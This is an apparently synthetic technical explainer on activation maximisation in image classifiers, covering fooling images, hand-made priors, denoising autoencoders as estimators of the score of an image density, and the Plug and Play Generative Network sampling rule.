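# Denoising autoencoders as image priors for activation maximisation

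## Why do images made to excite a neuron need a prior?

Activation maximisation is a method for studying what a single neuron in an artificial neural network detects. A researcher picks a target neuron and searches for an input that makes it respond as strongly as possible. When the network processes images, the search produces an image that people can inspect. The method has a precedent in neuroscience. In the 1950s Hubel and Wiesel showed a cat many images while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired for a bar of light at certain positions and orientations.

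A simpler approach is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and keep the ones that excite the neuron most. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019), a survey of the field, lists several drawbacks, including that the collection may not contain the most informative images. Also, if a photograph of a bird on a branch excites the neuron, it is unclear whether the neuron is responding to the bird or the branch. An image built from scratch could in principle show only the feature that matters, but the search for one tends to produce something unrecognisable unless it includes a prior, which is a model of what images look like.

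### Gradient ascent on an activation

A network receives an image as a list of numbers. AlexNet, the image classifier used in much of the early work, takes images of 227 by 227 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so each image is a vector x of 154,587 numbers. Each neuron's activation is a function of that vector, a(x). The neuron may be an output that stands for a class, such as "bell pepper", or a hidden unit in the middle of the network, whose role nobody specified in advance.

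Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, posed the search as an optimisation problem:

maximise a(x) over all x with ‖x‖ = ρ

Here ‖x‖ is the length of the vector and ρ a fixed number. Without some such limit the search could often raise the activation just by increasing the contrast of a pattern it had already found. To solve the problem they used gradient ascent. The gradient ∇a(x) has one entry for every pixel value, and each entry gives the rate at which the activation rises as that value increases. One update step is

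xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + η ∇a(xₜ)

where η is a small step size. The gradient comes from backpropagation, the procedure that also serves to train networks, except that here the network's weights stay fixed and the pixels change. Erhan and colleagues began from random pixels and rescaled x after each step to the average length of the training examples.

They tried this on 28 by 28 pixel images of handwritten digits and on 12 by 12 pixel patches of natural images. For a given neuron, nine random starts mostly led to roughly the same pattern, which surprised them because a function like a(x) can have many peaks. With 20 by 20 pixel patches, the starts no longer led to similar patterns. They suspected that the method had worked only because the small images were so simple, and doubted that it would work unchanged on larger ones.

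### Fooling images

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) applied gradient ascent to AlexNet trained on ImageNet, a set of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They started from the average ImageNet picture plus a little noise and stopped when the network's confidence in the chosen class reached 99.99%. The results were mostly unrecognisable, and they called such pictures fooling images.

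The same study also found such images without gradients, using an evolutionary search that mutates images at random and keeps those that score higher. One version changed pixels individually and, for 45 of the 1,000 classes, produced static-like pictures that AlexNet classified with at least 99% confidence. Another version evolved regular patterns and reached a median confidence of 88.11% across all classes, similar to the figure for natural images.

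Images made to excite a neuron need a prior largely because of what a classifier learns. Training gives it a rule for telling classes apart, and that rule applies to every possible input, including the many that look nothing like photographs. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the region belonging to a class can therefore be much larger than the area its training examples occupy. An image deep inside the region can get a very confident label while lying far from any real member of the class. Training also doesn't penalise a strong response to static. *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2015) describes such networks as essentially "unspecified" outside the natural images used to train them.

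It remains to explain why the search goes there, when it could climb towards a good photograph of a pepper instead. Natural images are a very thin subset of pixel space. Neighbouring pixels mostly agree, and edges continue over long distances. To turn one plausible picture into another, by moving the light or rotating the object, thousands of pixels have to change in concert, and few of the 154,587 available directions achieve this. The gradient has no particular reason to point along them. Uncoordinated changes, on the other hand, are very effective. For a small change d,

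a(x + d) ≈ a(x) + ∇a(x) · d

and if each pixel value may move by at most δ, the best choice of d raises the activation by δ times the sum of the absolute values of all the gradient's entries. With over 150,000 terms in that sum, a change too faint to notice in any one pixel can add up to a large effect. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, likewise point to earlier work that traces these images to the locally linear behaviour of networks.

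Such images also typically have extreme pixel values, fine high-frequency texture, and scattered copies of one motif with no overall arrangement. Yosinski and colleagues tentatively explain the texture. In the first layer of the networks they examined, filters for coarse edges had an average activation of 90, against 5.4 for filters for the finest edges. Later layers may need larger weights on the fine filters to use both kinds of information. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by those same weights, so the gradient that reaches the pixels would contain too much fine detail. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) attributes high-frequency patterns in its own visualisations to strided convolutions, layers whose filters skip pixels as they move across the image. This could happen alongside the effect that Yosinski and colleagues describe.

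The scattered copies have a simpler cause, which is that repeating a feature can raise the network's score for a class. An extra pair of ears, for example, raises the score for "fox", even though no fox has two pairs. When Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the repeated elements from their evolved images, the network's confidence often fell slightly.

Fooling images are of little use for learning what a neuron contributes when the network processes photographs, because the network will never meet such patterns. They do excite the neuron, though, and a method that excludes them hides this fact, which matters for security research. The early fooling images prompted a good deal of that research. Retraining the network is not much of an alternative, because it replaces the network one set out to study. It also had limited success when Nguyen and colleagues added fooling images to the training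 set as a class of their own. On handwritten digits, 15 rounds of this brought no protection. On ImageNet, the network's median confidence in newly evolved images dropped from 88.1% to 11.7%, but the retrained network had apparently learned to recognise the style of that particular image generator, since it also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures made in the same way into the new class.

### Priors made by hand

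The usual remedy is to leave the network alone and restrict the search. A penalty R(x) that is large for unnatural images turns the objective into

maximise a(x) − R(x)

Yosinski and colleagues use a more flexible form. After each gradient step, they apply an operation r that makes the image slightly more regular: x ← r(x + η ∇a(x)). This operation does not have to correspond to the gradient of any penalty.

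The oldest of these penalties on large classifiers is L2 decay. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) maximised the score of a class minus λ‖x‖², the sum of squared pixel values times a constant. Pixel values were measured relative to the average training image, so the penalty pulls every pixel towards that average. When the image is optimised step by step, L2 decay multiplies it by a number just below one at each step. This stops a few extreme pixels from dominating, and some features of the class become visible, such as dog faces or cup handles. But the penalty doesn't depend on how the pixels are arranged, so shuffling a portrait's pixels into static leaves the penalty unchanged.

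Gaussian blur does take the arrangement of pixels into account, because it replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. This damps fine texture. Yosinski and colleagues applied it every few steps, and in some settings they also zeroed pixels that were faint or contributed little to the activation. The images improved markedly, and they report that one could guess the class from a set of images in nearly every case. But blur softens real edges along with the noise. They also had to search for good settings, trying 300 random combinations and choosing four by eye, each of which gave a different style of picture for the same neuron.

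Total variation, which Mahendran and Vedaldi used, adds up the differences between adjacent pixels. *Demystifying Brain Tumour Segmentation Networks* (2019) notes that this smooths an image while keeping its edges sharp. Along a row of pixels, the sum of absolute differences is the same whether the brightness climbs from dark to light in one jump or over twenty pixels. A sum of squared differences would be lower for the gradual climb, and so would favour a blurred edge. (The first version of Mahendran and Vedaldi's penalty used squared differences, as they later pointed out.) But total variation compares only neighbouring pixels, so a picture of six half-peppers can be as smooth as a picture of one whole pepper.

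Jitter shifts the image by a random amount before each gradient step, rather than penalising the image directly. Only patterns that excite the neuron in many positions survive, and textures that depend on exact alignment with the network's pixel grid tend to cancel out. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that jitter gave larger and crisper structures. According to *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016), it leaves unnatural colours and repeated fragments that don't form a sensible whole. It also doesn't always remove fine texture. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* combined blur with random shifts and scaling, and some high-frequency patterns remained.

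Nguyen and colleagues conclude in their 2019 survey that such regularisers match only the local statistics of natural images. Other heuristics aim at the overall layout, for instance by favouring changes near the centre of the picture. They help somewhat but add more settings to tune. Hand-made priors are still in use. In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) describe the picture by its spatial frequencies instead of its pixels and add random shifts, scaling and rotation. For one of their networks, MobileNet, the result for "ladybug" is still a cluster of several ladybugs. They take this as a sign that the network relies on local features, but judging from the picture alone, the cause could equally be a weakness of the prior.

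### The prior as a probability density

These penalties only crudely capture which images are likely. A probability density p(x) does so exactly, by assigning every possible image a number, zero or greater, with an integral of one over all images. Of two regions of equal size, the one with the higher average density is more probable. For natural images, p(x) should be high near plausible photographs and practically zero for static. It will also have many modes, which are separate regions of high density. Pictures of bell peppers might have one mode for a single pepper in close-up and another for a heap on a market stall, with few plausible pictures in between.

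In *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016) reinterpret the earlier methods in these terms. A search without a prior corresponds to a uniform p(x), in which all images are equally likely. L2 decay corresponds to a Gaussian density centred on the average image. That density has only one mode and treats each pixel as independent, so a picture drawn from it at random would be coloured static. This helps explain why L2 decay protects so poorly against static. Blur, total variation and jitter also serve as simple priors, although jitter has no explicit formula as a density.

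The neuron enters as a second probability, p(y|x), the probability of the label y given the image x. A classifier supplies it through the softmax function, which exponentiates the class scores and divides each by their sum. Multiplying the two gives the joint density of image and label:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x)

With the label fixed to the chosen class, this product is proportional to p(x|y), the density of images given that class. Nguyen and colleagues describe it as a product of experts in which each factor imposes a soft constraint. The prior favours images that look natural, and the condition p(y|x) favours images that the network assigns to the class. The constraints are soft because a factor rules out an image only if it is zero, but a very low value in one factor is hard to make up for in the other. Suppose a fooling image has a class probability of 0.9999 and an ordinary photograph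 only 0.6. Without the prior, the fooling image would rank higher. But if the density p(x) is a thousand times higher at the photograph, the photograph's product is about 600 times that of the fooling image.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, log p(x) + log p(y|x), which has the same form as the earlier objective, an activation minus a penalty. The second term is the logarithm of the softmax probability. Simonyan and colleagues had preferred to maximise the raw class score, because a search can raise the probability just by lowering the scores of other classes, and the images they got by maximising the probability were poor. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the real problem was numerical, since the gradient of the probability vanishes when the probability is near zero, while the gradient of its logarithm does not. For hidden neurons, the 2019 survey applies the same softmax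 across all the units in a layer.

The quality of the images then depends heavily on p(x), and no one knows how to write a formula by hand for what photographs look like. In 2015, Yosinski and colleagues produced images of beetles whose structure extended over more than 100 pixels, even with simple priors. Many researchers had thought it hopeless to get realistic images out of a classifier, because a network can learn to recognise a jaguar by its spots and ignore its four legs. Yosinski and colleagues inferred that the classifier stores more about whole objects than these critics assumed, and that earlier priors may have been too weak. If so, a carefully designed or learned p(x) might reveal more of what the classifier stores.

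Learning the density from photographs was difficult. In 2014 Nguyen and colleagues noted that a model of p(x) could be used to identify fooling images by their low density, but that the generative models of the time did not scale to data like ImageNet. Gradient ascent, however, needs only the gradient of log p(x). Nguyen and colleagues therefore used a denoising autoencoder in their 2016 samplers. This network is trained to recover clean images from noisy copies, and it approximates that gradient without computing the density.

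## How does a denoising autoencoder point towards more natural images?

A denoising autoencoder (DAE) can serve as a prior because its estimates of clean images depend on which images are likely. Subtracting the noisy input from the best possible estimate gives a vector in pixel space that points towards more probable images. This vector is proportional to a score, the gradient of the logarithm of a density.

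### Training on noisy copies

A DAE has two parts. The encoder f turns the input into a list of internal activations, and the decoder g turns that list back into an image. Together they give the reconstruction R(x) = g(f(x)). (The letter R stood for a penalty earlier; from here on it stands for the reconstruction.)

Training requires a collection of images but no labels. Let u be a clean image from the collection. For every pixel value, the training program draws a random number from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. These numbers form the noise ε, and the network receives x = u + ε. The loss is the squared distance between the output and the clean image, averaged over images and noise:

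L = E ‖R(u + ε) − u‖²

The experimenter chooses the noise level σ before training. In *Image Restoration using Autoencoding Priors*, Bigdeli and Zwicker (2017) set it to 25, about 10% of the range of pixel values.

Without noise, a network could bring this loss to zero by copying its input and learn nothing about images. Many autoencoders prevent copying with a bottleneck, a middle layer too small to hold the whole input. In a DAE, the noise already makes copying a poor strategy, because a copy keeps all the noise and so has a loss of σ² per pixel value. Bigdeli and Zwicker's network is 20 convolutional layers in a row, with no bottleneck.

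### The best reconstruction is an average

A noisy image doesn't determine the clean one, since many clean images could have led to the same x. The network has to give a single answer c. Let ū be the mean of all the candidates, each weighted by its probability given x. Then the expected squared error of the answer splits into two terms:

E[‖u − c‖² | x] = E[‖u − ū‖² | x] + ‖ū − c‖²

The first term is the spread of the candidates around their mean, and the network can do nothing about it. The second is zero when c = ū. So the best reconstruction is the average of the clean images that could have produced x:

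R(x) = ∫ u p(u) N(x; u, σ²) du / ∫ p(u) N(x; u, σ²) du

Here N(x; u, σ²) is the Gaussian density of x around the clean image u. A candidate u gets more weight if it is common, which makes p(u) large, and if it is close to x, which makes the Gaussian factor large. Alain and Bengio (2012) state this average in the first half of Theorem 1 in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*. They point out that the average covers a larger neighbourhood of x when the noise level is higher.

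Suppose an image has one pixel, whose clean value is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the noise has standard deviation σ = 0.5. For an input of 0.5, the clean value is 1 with 98% probability, and the best output is 0.96. For an input of 0, both values are equally likely, and the best output is their average, 0, which no clean image has. With photographs, this averaging produces blur.

### From the average to the score

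The denominator of the formula above is itself a density:

p_σ(x) = ∫ p(u) N(x; u, σ²) du

It describes the noisy images that the DAE meets during training. It is also the data density p after blurring, because the probability of each clean image spreads out over a Gaussian cloud of width σ. (This blur acts on the density over the space of images, not on the pictures.)

To find the score of p_σ, one differentiates under the integral. The gradient of the Gaussian with respect to x is the Gaussian itself times (u − x)/σ², so

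σ² ∇p_σ(x) = ∫ (u − x) p(u) N(x; u, σ²) du

Dividing both sides by p_σ(x) turns the right-hand side into the average candidate minus x, which is R(x) − x. On the left, ∇p_σ(x)/p_σ(x) equals ∇log p_σ(x). The result is

R(x) − x = σ² ∇log p_σ(x)

This identity is exact for the best possible DAE at every noise level above zero. It is a classical result in statistics, much older than denoising autoencoders. Reehorst and Schniter (2018), in *Regularization by Denoising*, give essentially the same proof and call the result Tweedie's formula, while some authors credit Miyasawa instead.

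Moving x to the other side gives R(x) = x + σ² ∇log p_σ(x), which has the same form as one step of gradient ascent on a neuron, with σ² as the step size. Passing an image through the DAE once therefore moves it one step uphill on the log of the blurred density.

### A Gaussian example

Again take images with one pixel, but let the clean values follow N(0, 4), a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 4. With σ = 1 the noise adds a variance of 1, so the noisy values follow N(0, 5). The logarithm of that density is −x²/10 plus a constant, and its slope is −x/5. The identity then gives

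R(x) = x − x/5 = 0.8x

For x = 3 the DAE returns 2.4, so the arrow R(x) − x is −0.6. Since σ² is 1, this is also the score of the blurred density. The score of the data density there is −x/4 = −0.75, so the arrow has the right direction but is a fifth too small. The loss of this DAE is 0.8, compared with 1 for a network that copies its input, so even the best reconstruction removes only a fifth of the error.

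For other noise levels the same calculation at x = 3 gives:

| σ | R(3) | R(3) − 3 | (R(3) − 3)/σ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −0.375 |
| 1 | 2.4 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| 0.5 | 2.82 | −0.18 | −0.706 |
| 0.1 | 2.993 | −0.0075 | −0.748 |

As the noise shrinks, the last column approaches −0.75, while the arrow itself almost vanishes.

An example with two pixels shows why the DAE's correction points towards natural images. Neighbouring pixels mostly agree, so a pair can be described by a shared brightness that varies a lot and a contrast that varies little. Suppose their variances are 4 and 0.01, and the noise in each has σ = 1. For Gaussian data, the best DAE multiplies each component by its variance divided by the variance plus σ², so it keeps 80% of the brightness and about 1% of the contrast. An input with the value 3 in both components comes out as 2.4 and 0.03, so most of the correction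 goes to the contrast, which hardly varies in the data.

Alain and Bengio describe a similar pattern for data that lie near a thin, curved subset of the space, as photographs do. The reconstruction preserves changes along the subset almost entirely, but pulls the input back when it moves off the subset. Gradient ascent on a neuron readily makes uncoordinated pixel changes, which mostly lead off the subset. The DAE's arrow should therefore oppose these changes but allow the coordinated ones that turn one plausible picture into another.

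### Small noise and score matching

The blurred density isn't quite what a prior for clean images should describe. A typical draw from p_σ is a photograph with noise on it, which is practically impossible under p. The second half of Alain and Bengio's Theorem 1 concerns what happens as the noise level goes to zero:

R(x) = x + σ² ∇log p(x) + o(σ²)

The last term stands for a remainder that shrinks faster than σ². So (R(x) − x)/σ² approaches the score of the data density itself.

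Their proof begins by writing the arrow as an average over noise:

R(x) − x = E[p(x + ε) ε] / E[p(x + ε)]

For small noise, p(x + ε) is close to p(x) + ∇p(x) · ε. The p(x) term drops out of the numerator because positive and negative noise cancel, and the remaining term averages to σ² ∇p(x). The denominator tends to p(x), so the quotient is σ² ∇log p(x). To check this, Alain and Bengio computed the best reconstruction numerically for a one-dimensional density. Their estimates approached the true ∇log p(x) as σ fell from 1 to 0.06.

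Two conditions of the theorem matter for images. The theorem holds point by point, so a noise level that is small enough for one image may be too large for another. It also requires that p(x) not be zero. For images, p is practically zero almost everywhere, including at the random pixels from which a search may start, and log p has no gradient where p is exactly zero. Some noise is therefore useful, because the blurred density is positive everywhere and its score gives the search a direction even far from any photograph.

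Alain and Bengio found their own reliance on vanishing noise "troubling". Bengio, Yao and colleagues (2013), in *Generalized Denoising Auto-Encoders as Generative Models*, list it among the limits of the result and add that large noise, comparable to the range of the input, works best in practice. The exact identity partly resolves this, because a DAE with large noise still estimates the score of a density, but a more heavily blurred one. The paper's other restrictions are to Gaussian noise, squared error and continuous data, and the derivation of the identity uses all three. With absolute instead of squared error, for instance, the best output for each pixel would be a median, and the proof would fail at its first step.

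Bengio and colleagues credit Pascal Vincent with the breakthrough that first gave these networks a formal interpretation as models of a density. In 2011 Vincent connected them to score matching, a method that Aapo Hyvärinen had proposed in 2005. Score matching fits a function ψ(x) to a score by making their mean squared difference small. For the blurred density this would mean minimising

E ‖ψ(x) − ∇log p_σ(x)‖²

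but nobody knows the score inside the brackets. During training, however, the clean image u behind each noisy x is available, and so is the vector (u − x)/σ², the score of the noise around that one image. Averaged over all the clean images that could have produced x, this vector equals ∇log p_σ(x), by the identity above. Putting it in place of the unknown score therefore changes the objective only by a constant that doesn't depend on ψ. Lecture notes from the University of Washington reach the same conclusion by expanding the square. With ψ(x) = (R(x) − x)/σ², the new objective becomes

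E ‖R(x) − u‖² / σ⁴

This objective is the DAE's loss times a constant, so training the network to remove noise is the same as fitting its scaled correction (output minus input) to the score of the blurred density.

Vincent's result is useful for real networks, which all fall short of the best reconstruction, because it means that a lower denoising loss gives a lower average error in the score. As Reehorst and Schniter note, the distance between a network's output and the ideal output is σ² times the distance between the two scores. At σ = 0.1, an error of 0.01 in the output becomes an error of 1 in the score. Lowering the noise level therefore brings the target closer to the data density but magnifies the network's mistakes. The average also covers only noisy images of the kind used in training, so it is a poor guide to the error in places that the noise rarely reaches, where the arrows may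 lead to false modes.

### The arrows do not give the density

The score estimated by a DAE determines ratios of the blurred density p_σ(x) between points, but not the value of p_σ(x) or p(x). Multiplying a density by a constant leaves the gradient of its logarithm unchanged, so the score cannot fix the overall scale. In the Gaussian example, integrating the score −x/5 from 0 to 3 gives −0.9, so the blurred density at 3 is e^(−0.9), or about 0.41, times its value at 0. Alain and Bengio do the same in higher dimensions by adding up the estimated scores at points on a straight line between two inputs. In principle, this could show how much more probable a photograph is than a fooling image. But the line between them would pass through regions with few training examples, and errors in the estimated scores would enter the sum.

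A short arrow doesn't necessarily mean that an image is likely, because a DAE can also leave an unlikely image almost unchanged. Some earlier work had treated low reconstruction error as a sign that an image was likely. Alain and Bengio tested this idea on 10,000 points along a spiral in the plane, using a DAE with 1,000 hidden units and a noise level of 0.01. The arrows pointed to the nearest part of the spiral and were close to zero on the spiral itself. They were also close to zero halfway between two of its arms, where there were no data, because the arrows on either side pointed in opposite directions. Similarly, for the pixel with clean values of −1 and 1, the arrow vanishes at 0, where the blurred density has a minimum.

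Bigdeli and Zwicker nevertheless built a successful prior from the length of the arrow. They used it for image restoration, which means recovering a sharp photograph from a blurred or low-resolution one. They searched for an image that matched the damaged photograph and kept ‖R(x) − x‖² small. Using one DAE for all tasks, their method roughly matched networks trained specifically to enlarge images, and slightly outperformed earlier methods at removing blur of a known kind. They acknowledged that the prior could have false minima in regions of low density, but did not encounter any, because the damaged photograph kept guiding the search towards natural images. Activation maximisation has no such photograph to guide it, so the same weakness could do more harm there.

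Bigdeli and Zwicker also found that their DAE, trained only on noisy images, worked poorly on the cleaner ones that arose during the search. Adding fresh noise to each image before passing it to the DAE improved the enlarged pictures by about 1.7 decibels on a standard measure of pixel accuracy. In the same tests, their method and the best competing one differed by at most about 0.9 decibels. A prior that is correct in theory can therefore perform badly if the search produces images unlike those the prior was trained on.

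### Do the arrows form a gradient field?

Adding up scores along a path gives a meaningful ratio only if every path between the same two images gives the same total. This is true for the gradient of any function, just as the height difference between two villages is the same by every road. It needn't be true for an arbitrary field of arrows. If the arrows swirl around a centre, for example, following them in a full circle gives a positive total, even though the path ends at the image where it began.

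The Jacobian of R shows whether the arrows have such swirl. It is the table of derivatives ∂Rᵢ/∂xⱼ, which give the effect of input pixel j on output pixel i. The arrows are a gradient if this table is symmetric everywhere, so that pixel j affects pixel i exactly as much as i affects j. The best possible DAE has a symmetric Jacobian because, by the identity, it is the identity matrix plus σ² times the second derivatives of log p_σ, and second derivatives do not depend on the order of differentiation. A trained network only approximates that DAE, and its loss does not force its Jacobian to be exactly symmetric.

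Alain and Bengio noticed this problem in networks with a single hidden layer. They argued that such a network has a symmetric Jacobian only when its weights are tied, meaning that the decoder reuses the encoder's weights. Yet their experiments went much better with untied weights. Im, Belghanzi and Memisevic (2015), in *Conservativeness of untied auto-encoders*, corrected the argument by showing that tied weights are sufficient but not necessary. They also trained untied networks on handwritten digits and found that the symmetric part of the Jacobian made up between 95% and 99% of its squared size, compared with about 50% for a matrix of independent random numbers. These networks were plain autoencoders and contractive ones, which are penalised during training for responding strongly to changes in their input. That penalty closely resembles denoising with little noise.

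In work on restoring photographs, Romano, Elad and Milanfar had proposed a penalty based on a denoiser R, ½ xᵀ(x − R(x)), and algorithms that treated x − R(x) as its gradient. Reehorst and Schniter showed that this requires the denoiser to have a symmetric Jacobian and to meet a further condition on how it responds to changes in contrast. They also proved that if the Jacobian is not symmetric, no penalty of any form has x − R(x) as its gradient. In one of their experiments, with a median filter as the denoiser, the algorithm converged as intended, but the quantity it was meant to minimise did not decrease.

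They then measured the asymmetry of several denoisers on 17 image patches of 16 by 16 pixels. They divided the squared size of the difference between the Jacobian and its mirror image by the squared size of the Jacobian. The median filter scored 1.50 and BM3D, a widely used hand-designed method, scored 1.22. DnCNN, a deep network trained to remove noise, scored only 0.017. Reehorst and Schniter call all of these far from symmetric, and *Solving Imaging Inverse Problems Using Plug-and-Play Denoisers* (2025) also lists deep denoisers among those that fail the condition. On the scale of Im and colleagues, however, a score of 0.017 corresponds to a symmetric share of 99.6%. This may be partly because any network that mostly copies its input has a nearly symmetric Jacobian. The theorem rules out an exact penalty for DnCNN, but the measurement suggests that its arrows are not far from a gradient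 field, at least on small patches.

Reehorst and Schniter use the score to explain why the restoration algorithms work. If a network's arrows are close to the score of the blurred density, an algorithm can use them in place of the true score, even if they aren't the gradient of any function. *Learned reconstruction methods with convergence guarantees* (2022) also stresses that this interpretation doesn't require a symmetric Jacobian. The same reasoning applies to activation maximisation, which uses the arrows and never evaluates p(x). But if the arrows aren't a gradient, the search isn't strictly combining the neuron with a density, and part of its movement may be swirl that no density accounts for. Measuring that part directly would be laborious for images of the size AlexNet takes, because a DAE's full Jacobian would have about 24 billion entries.

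## How are the prior and the neuron combined into a sampler?

Plug and Play Generative Networks (PPGNs), the samplers that Nguyen and colleagues introduced in 2016, change an image in small steps. Each step adds a move along the score of the prior, a move along the gradient of the target neuron, and random noise. This procedure is a simplified form of Langevin sampling, a standard method for drawing samples from a density when only its score is known. The simplifications make the sampler easy to tune but change the density it draws from.

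### Markov chains and the accept step

A density such as p(x|y) specifies which images are likely, but not how to produce one. Markov chain methods can start from any image and repeatedly change it at random, using a rule that depends only on the current image. With a suitable rule, the chain eventually spends time in each region of image space in proportion to that region's probability.

The Metropolis–Hastings method is the basic example. At each step it proposes a new image x′ = x + N(0, s²), where N(0, s²) is independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation s on every pixel value. It then computes the ratio α = p(x′)/p(x). If α is at least one, the chain moves to x′. If not, it moves to x′ with probability α and otherwise stays at x.

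To see why this works, suppose that image A is twice as probable as image B. The chain is as likely to propose a move from A to B as from B to A, but it accepts every move from B to A and only half of those from A to B. Moves in the two directions are therefore equally frequent when the chain spends twice as much time at A as at B.

Any unknown constant in front of p cancels in the ratio. However, a DAE doesn't directly provide even the ratio, and blind proposals are very inefficient in high dimensions. For example, suppose p is a standard Gaussian in the 154,587 dimensions of an AlexNet image. From a typical point, a proposal with s = 0.1 lowers the log density by about 770, so the chain almost never moves. s has to be reduced to about 0.006 before the chain accepts about a quarter of its proposals.

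### Langevin sampling

Langevin sampling uses the score to make better proposals:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + (s²/2) ∇log p(xₜ) + N(0, s²)

The middle term, called the drift, moves the image towards higher density, while the noise keeps it from settling on a peak. The factor s²/2 sets the balance between them. The chain samples from the correct density only in the limit of small steps, and *Hitchhiker's guide on the relation of Energy-Based Models with other generative models* (2024) points out that the resulting bias appears even for a simple target. For a single pixel with density N(0, 1), the score is −x and the variance of the chain settles at 1/(1 − s²/4) instead of 1, which is 1.0025 for s = 0.1 and 1.33 for s = 1.

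An accept step removes this bias, which gives the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA). Because the drift favours some directions, the ratio must also account for how likely the chain is to propose the move and its reverse. *Gaussian-Bernoulli RBMs Without Tears* (2022) writes the acceptance probability as the smaller of 1 and

p(x′) q(x|x′) / [p(x) q(x′|x)]

where q(x′|x) is the density with which the chain proposes x′ from x. As s shrinks, this probability approaches one, so skipping the accept step does little harm if the steps are small. It also avoids any need to compare values of p. Hyvärinen (2024), in *A noise-corrected Langevin algorithm and sampling by half-denoising*, suggests that this need may be why the accept step is rare in deep learning.

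### The PPGN update rule

Nguyen and colleagues drop the accept step and report reasonable samples even with moderate step sizes. They also let the sizes of the drift and the noise vary independently. Since the logarithm of p(x)p(y|x) is a sum, the drift splits into two parts, and each gets its own multiplier:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε₁ ∇log p(xₜ) + ε₂ ∇log p(y|xₜ) + N(0, ε₃²)

The ε₁ term moves the image towards a more natural one of any class. The ε₂ term moves it towards one that the condition network, which contains the target neuron, assigns more confidently to the chosen class. The ε₃ term adds noise, so that the chain can reach different images. (The 2019 survey swaps the names ε₁ and ε₂.)

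With a DAE as the prior, R(xₜ) − xₜ replaces ∇log p(xₜ), and ε₁ absorbs the factor σ² between them. In each step, the program runs the DAE and the condition network on the image, backpropagates the class's log probability to the pixels, and adds up the terms of the update. The method is called "plug and play" because a researcher can swap in another condition network without retraining the prior.

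Earlier methods correspond to particular settings of (ε₁, ε₂, ε₃). Gradient ascent without a prior is (0, 1, 0). L2 decay is (λ, 1, 0). The score of its Gaussian prior is proportional to −x, and with the constant absorbed into λ the rule becomes

xₜ₊₁ = (1 − λ)xₜ + ∇log p(y|xₜ)

For blur and similar operations, r(xₜ) replaces (1 − λ)xₜ. All of these methods have ε₃ = 0, so any variety in their results has to come from different starting images.

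The stated reason for separating the multipliers comes from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a method that samples a network's weights. It estimates each gradient from a small random batch of training data, which adds extra noise and upsets the fixed relation between drift and noise. *Data Subsampling for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022) adds that this extra noise is correlated between parameters, unlike the noise that Langevin sampling requires. The argument applies poorly to images, because the PPGN rule samples an image while the networks stay fixed, and no batch of training data enters the gradients. The better reason is that Nguyen and colleagues found a better trade-off between quality and diversity with separate multipliers, perhaps because the multipliers partly made up for the missing accept step.

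### Which class gradient to follow

A classifier computes a raw score, or logit, lⱼ for each class j, and the softmax turns these into probabilities pⱼ. Work on activation maximisation has used three different gradients for a chosen class c:

| Quantity to increase | Gradient |
|---|---|
| logit, l_c | ∇l_c |
| softmax, p_c | p_c (∇l_c − Σⱼ pⱼ ∇lⱼ) |
| log-softmax, log p_c | ∇l_c − Σⱼ pⱼ ∇lⱼ |

The sampler's drift is the gradient of log p(x) + log p(y|x), and the second term is the log-softmax, log p_c, rather than the softmax, p_c. The softmax gradient has the same direction but an extra factor of p_c, so it vanishes when the probability is near zero. Adding ∇p_c to the score of the prior in a Langevin sampler would also change the target distribution to p(x) exp(p_c). Since p_c lies between 0 and 1, the classifier term would then weight a perfect image of a pepper at most e (about 2.7)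 times as heavily as an image of anything else.

The logit gradient has a different flaw. By the definition of the softmax,

l_c = log p_c + log Σⱼ exp(lⱼ)

Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, interpret exp(l_c) as the joint density of image and class, up to a constant. Summing it over all classes then gives an unnormalised density of images, as *Defending Black-box Skeleton-based Human Activity Classifiers* (2022) explains. A sampler that adds the logit gradient to the score of a DAE therefore uses two image priors, the DAE's and one implicit in the classifier. Ordinary training does not directly constrain the classifier's prior, because adding the same number to all the logits of an image leaves the class probabilities unchanged. This prior can therefore be high for static. Grathwohl and colleagues trained their classifier on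 the joint density as well, and could then generate good samples from it.

Following the gradient of the logit alone can also raise the scores of similar classes. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues note that maximising the logit for hartebeest, an antelope, tends to produce an image that also strongly excites the "impala" neuron. The log-softmax gradient subtracts what the classes have in common. It also shrinks as p_c, the probability of the target class, approaches 1. With two classes it equals (1 − p_c) times the difference between the logit gradients, so at p_c = 0.9999 only a ten-thousandth of that difference remains. The logit gradient does not shrink in this way, so it can keep adding features, such as extra ears on a fox, after the target class already has a high probability.

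Even so, the theoretically correct gradient doesn't always give the best pictures. *Elucidating The Design Space of Classifier-Guided Diffusion Generation* (2023) examined the same choice in diffusion models, which remove noise at many levels, and found that strengthening the logit part relative to the sum over classes improved the samples markedly. For classes with Gaussian distributions, the paper shows that the log-softmax gradient combines differences between class centres, while the logit gradient points directly towards the centre of the chosen class.

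### Hidden neurons

A hidden neuron has no label, so the softmax across its layer replaces p(y|x). In the fifth convolutional layer of AlexNet, each of the 256 channels detects one feature at many positions. Nguyen and colleagues compare the target channel with the other channels at the same position, and afterwards discard samples whose softmax value is below 0.97.

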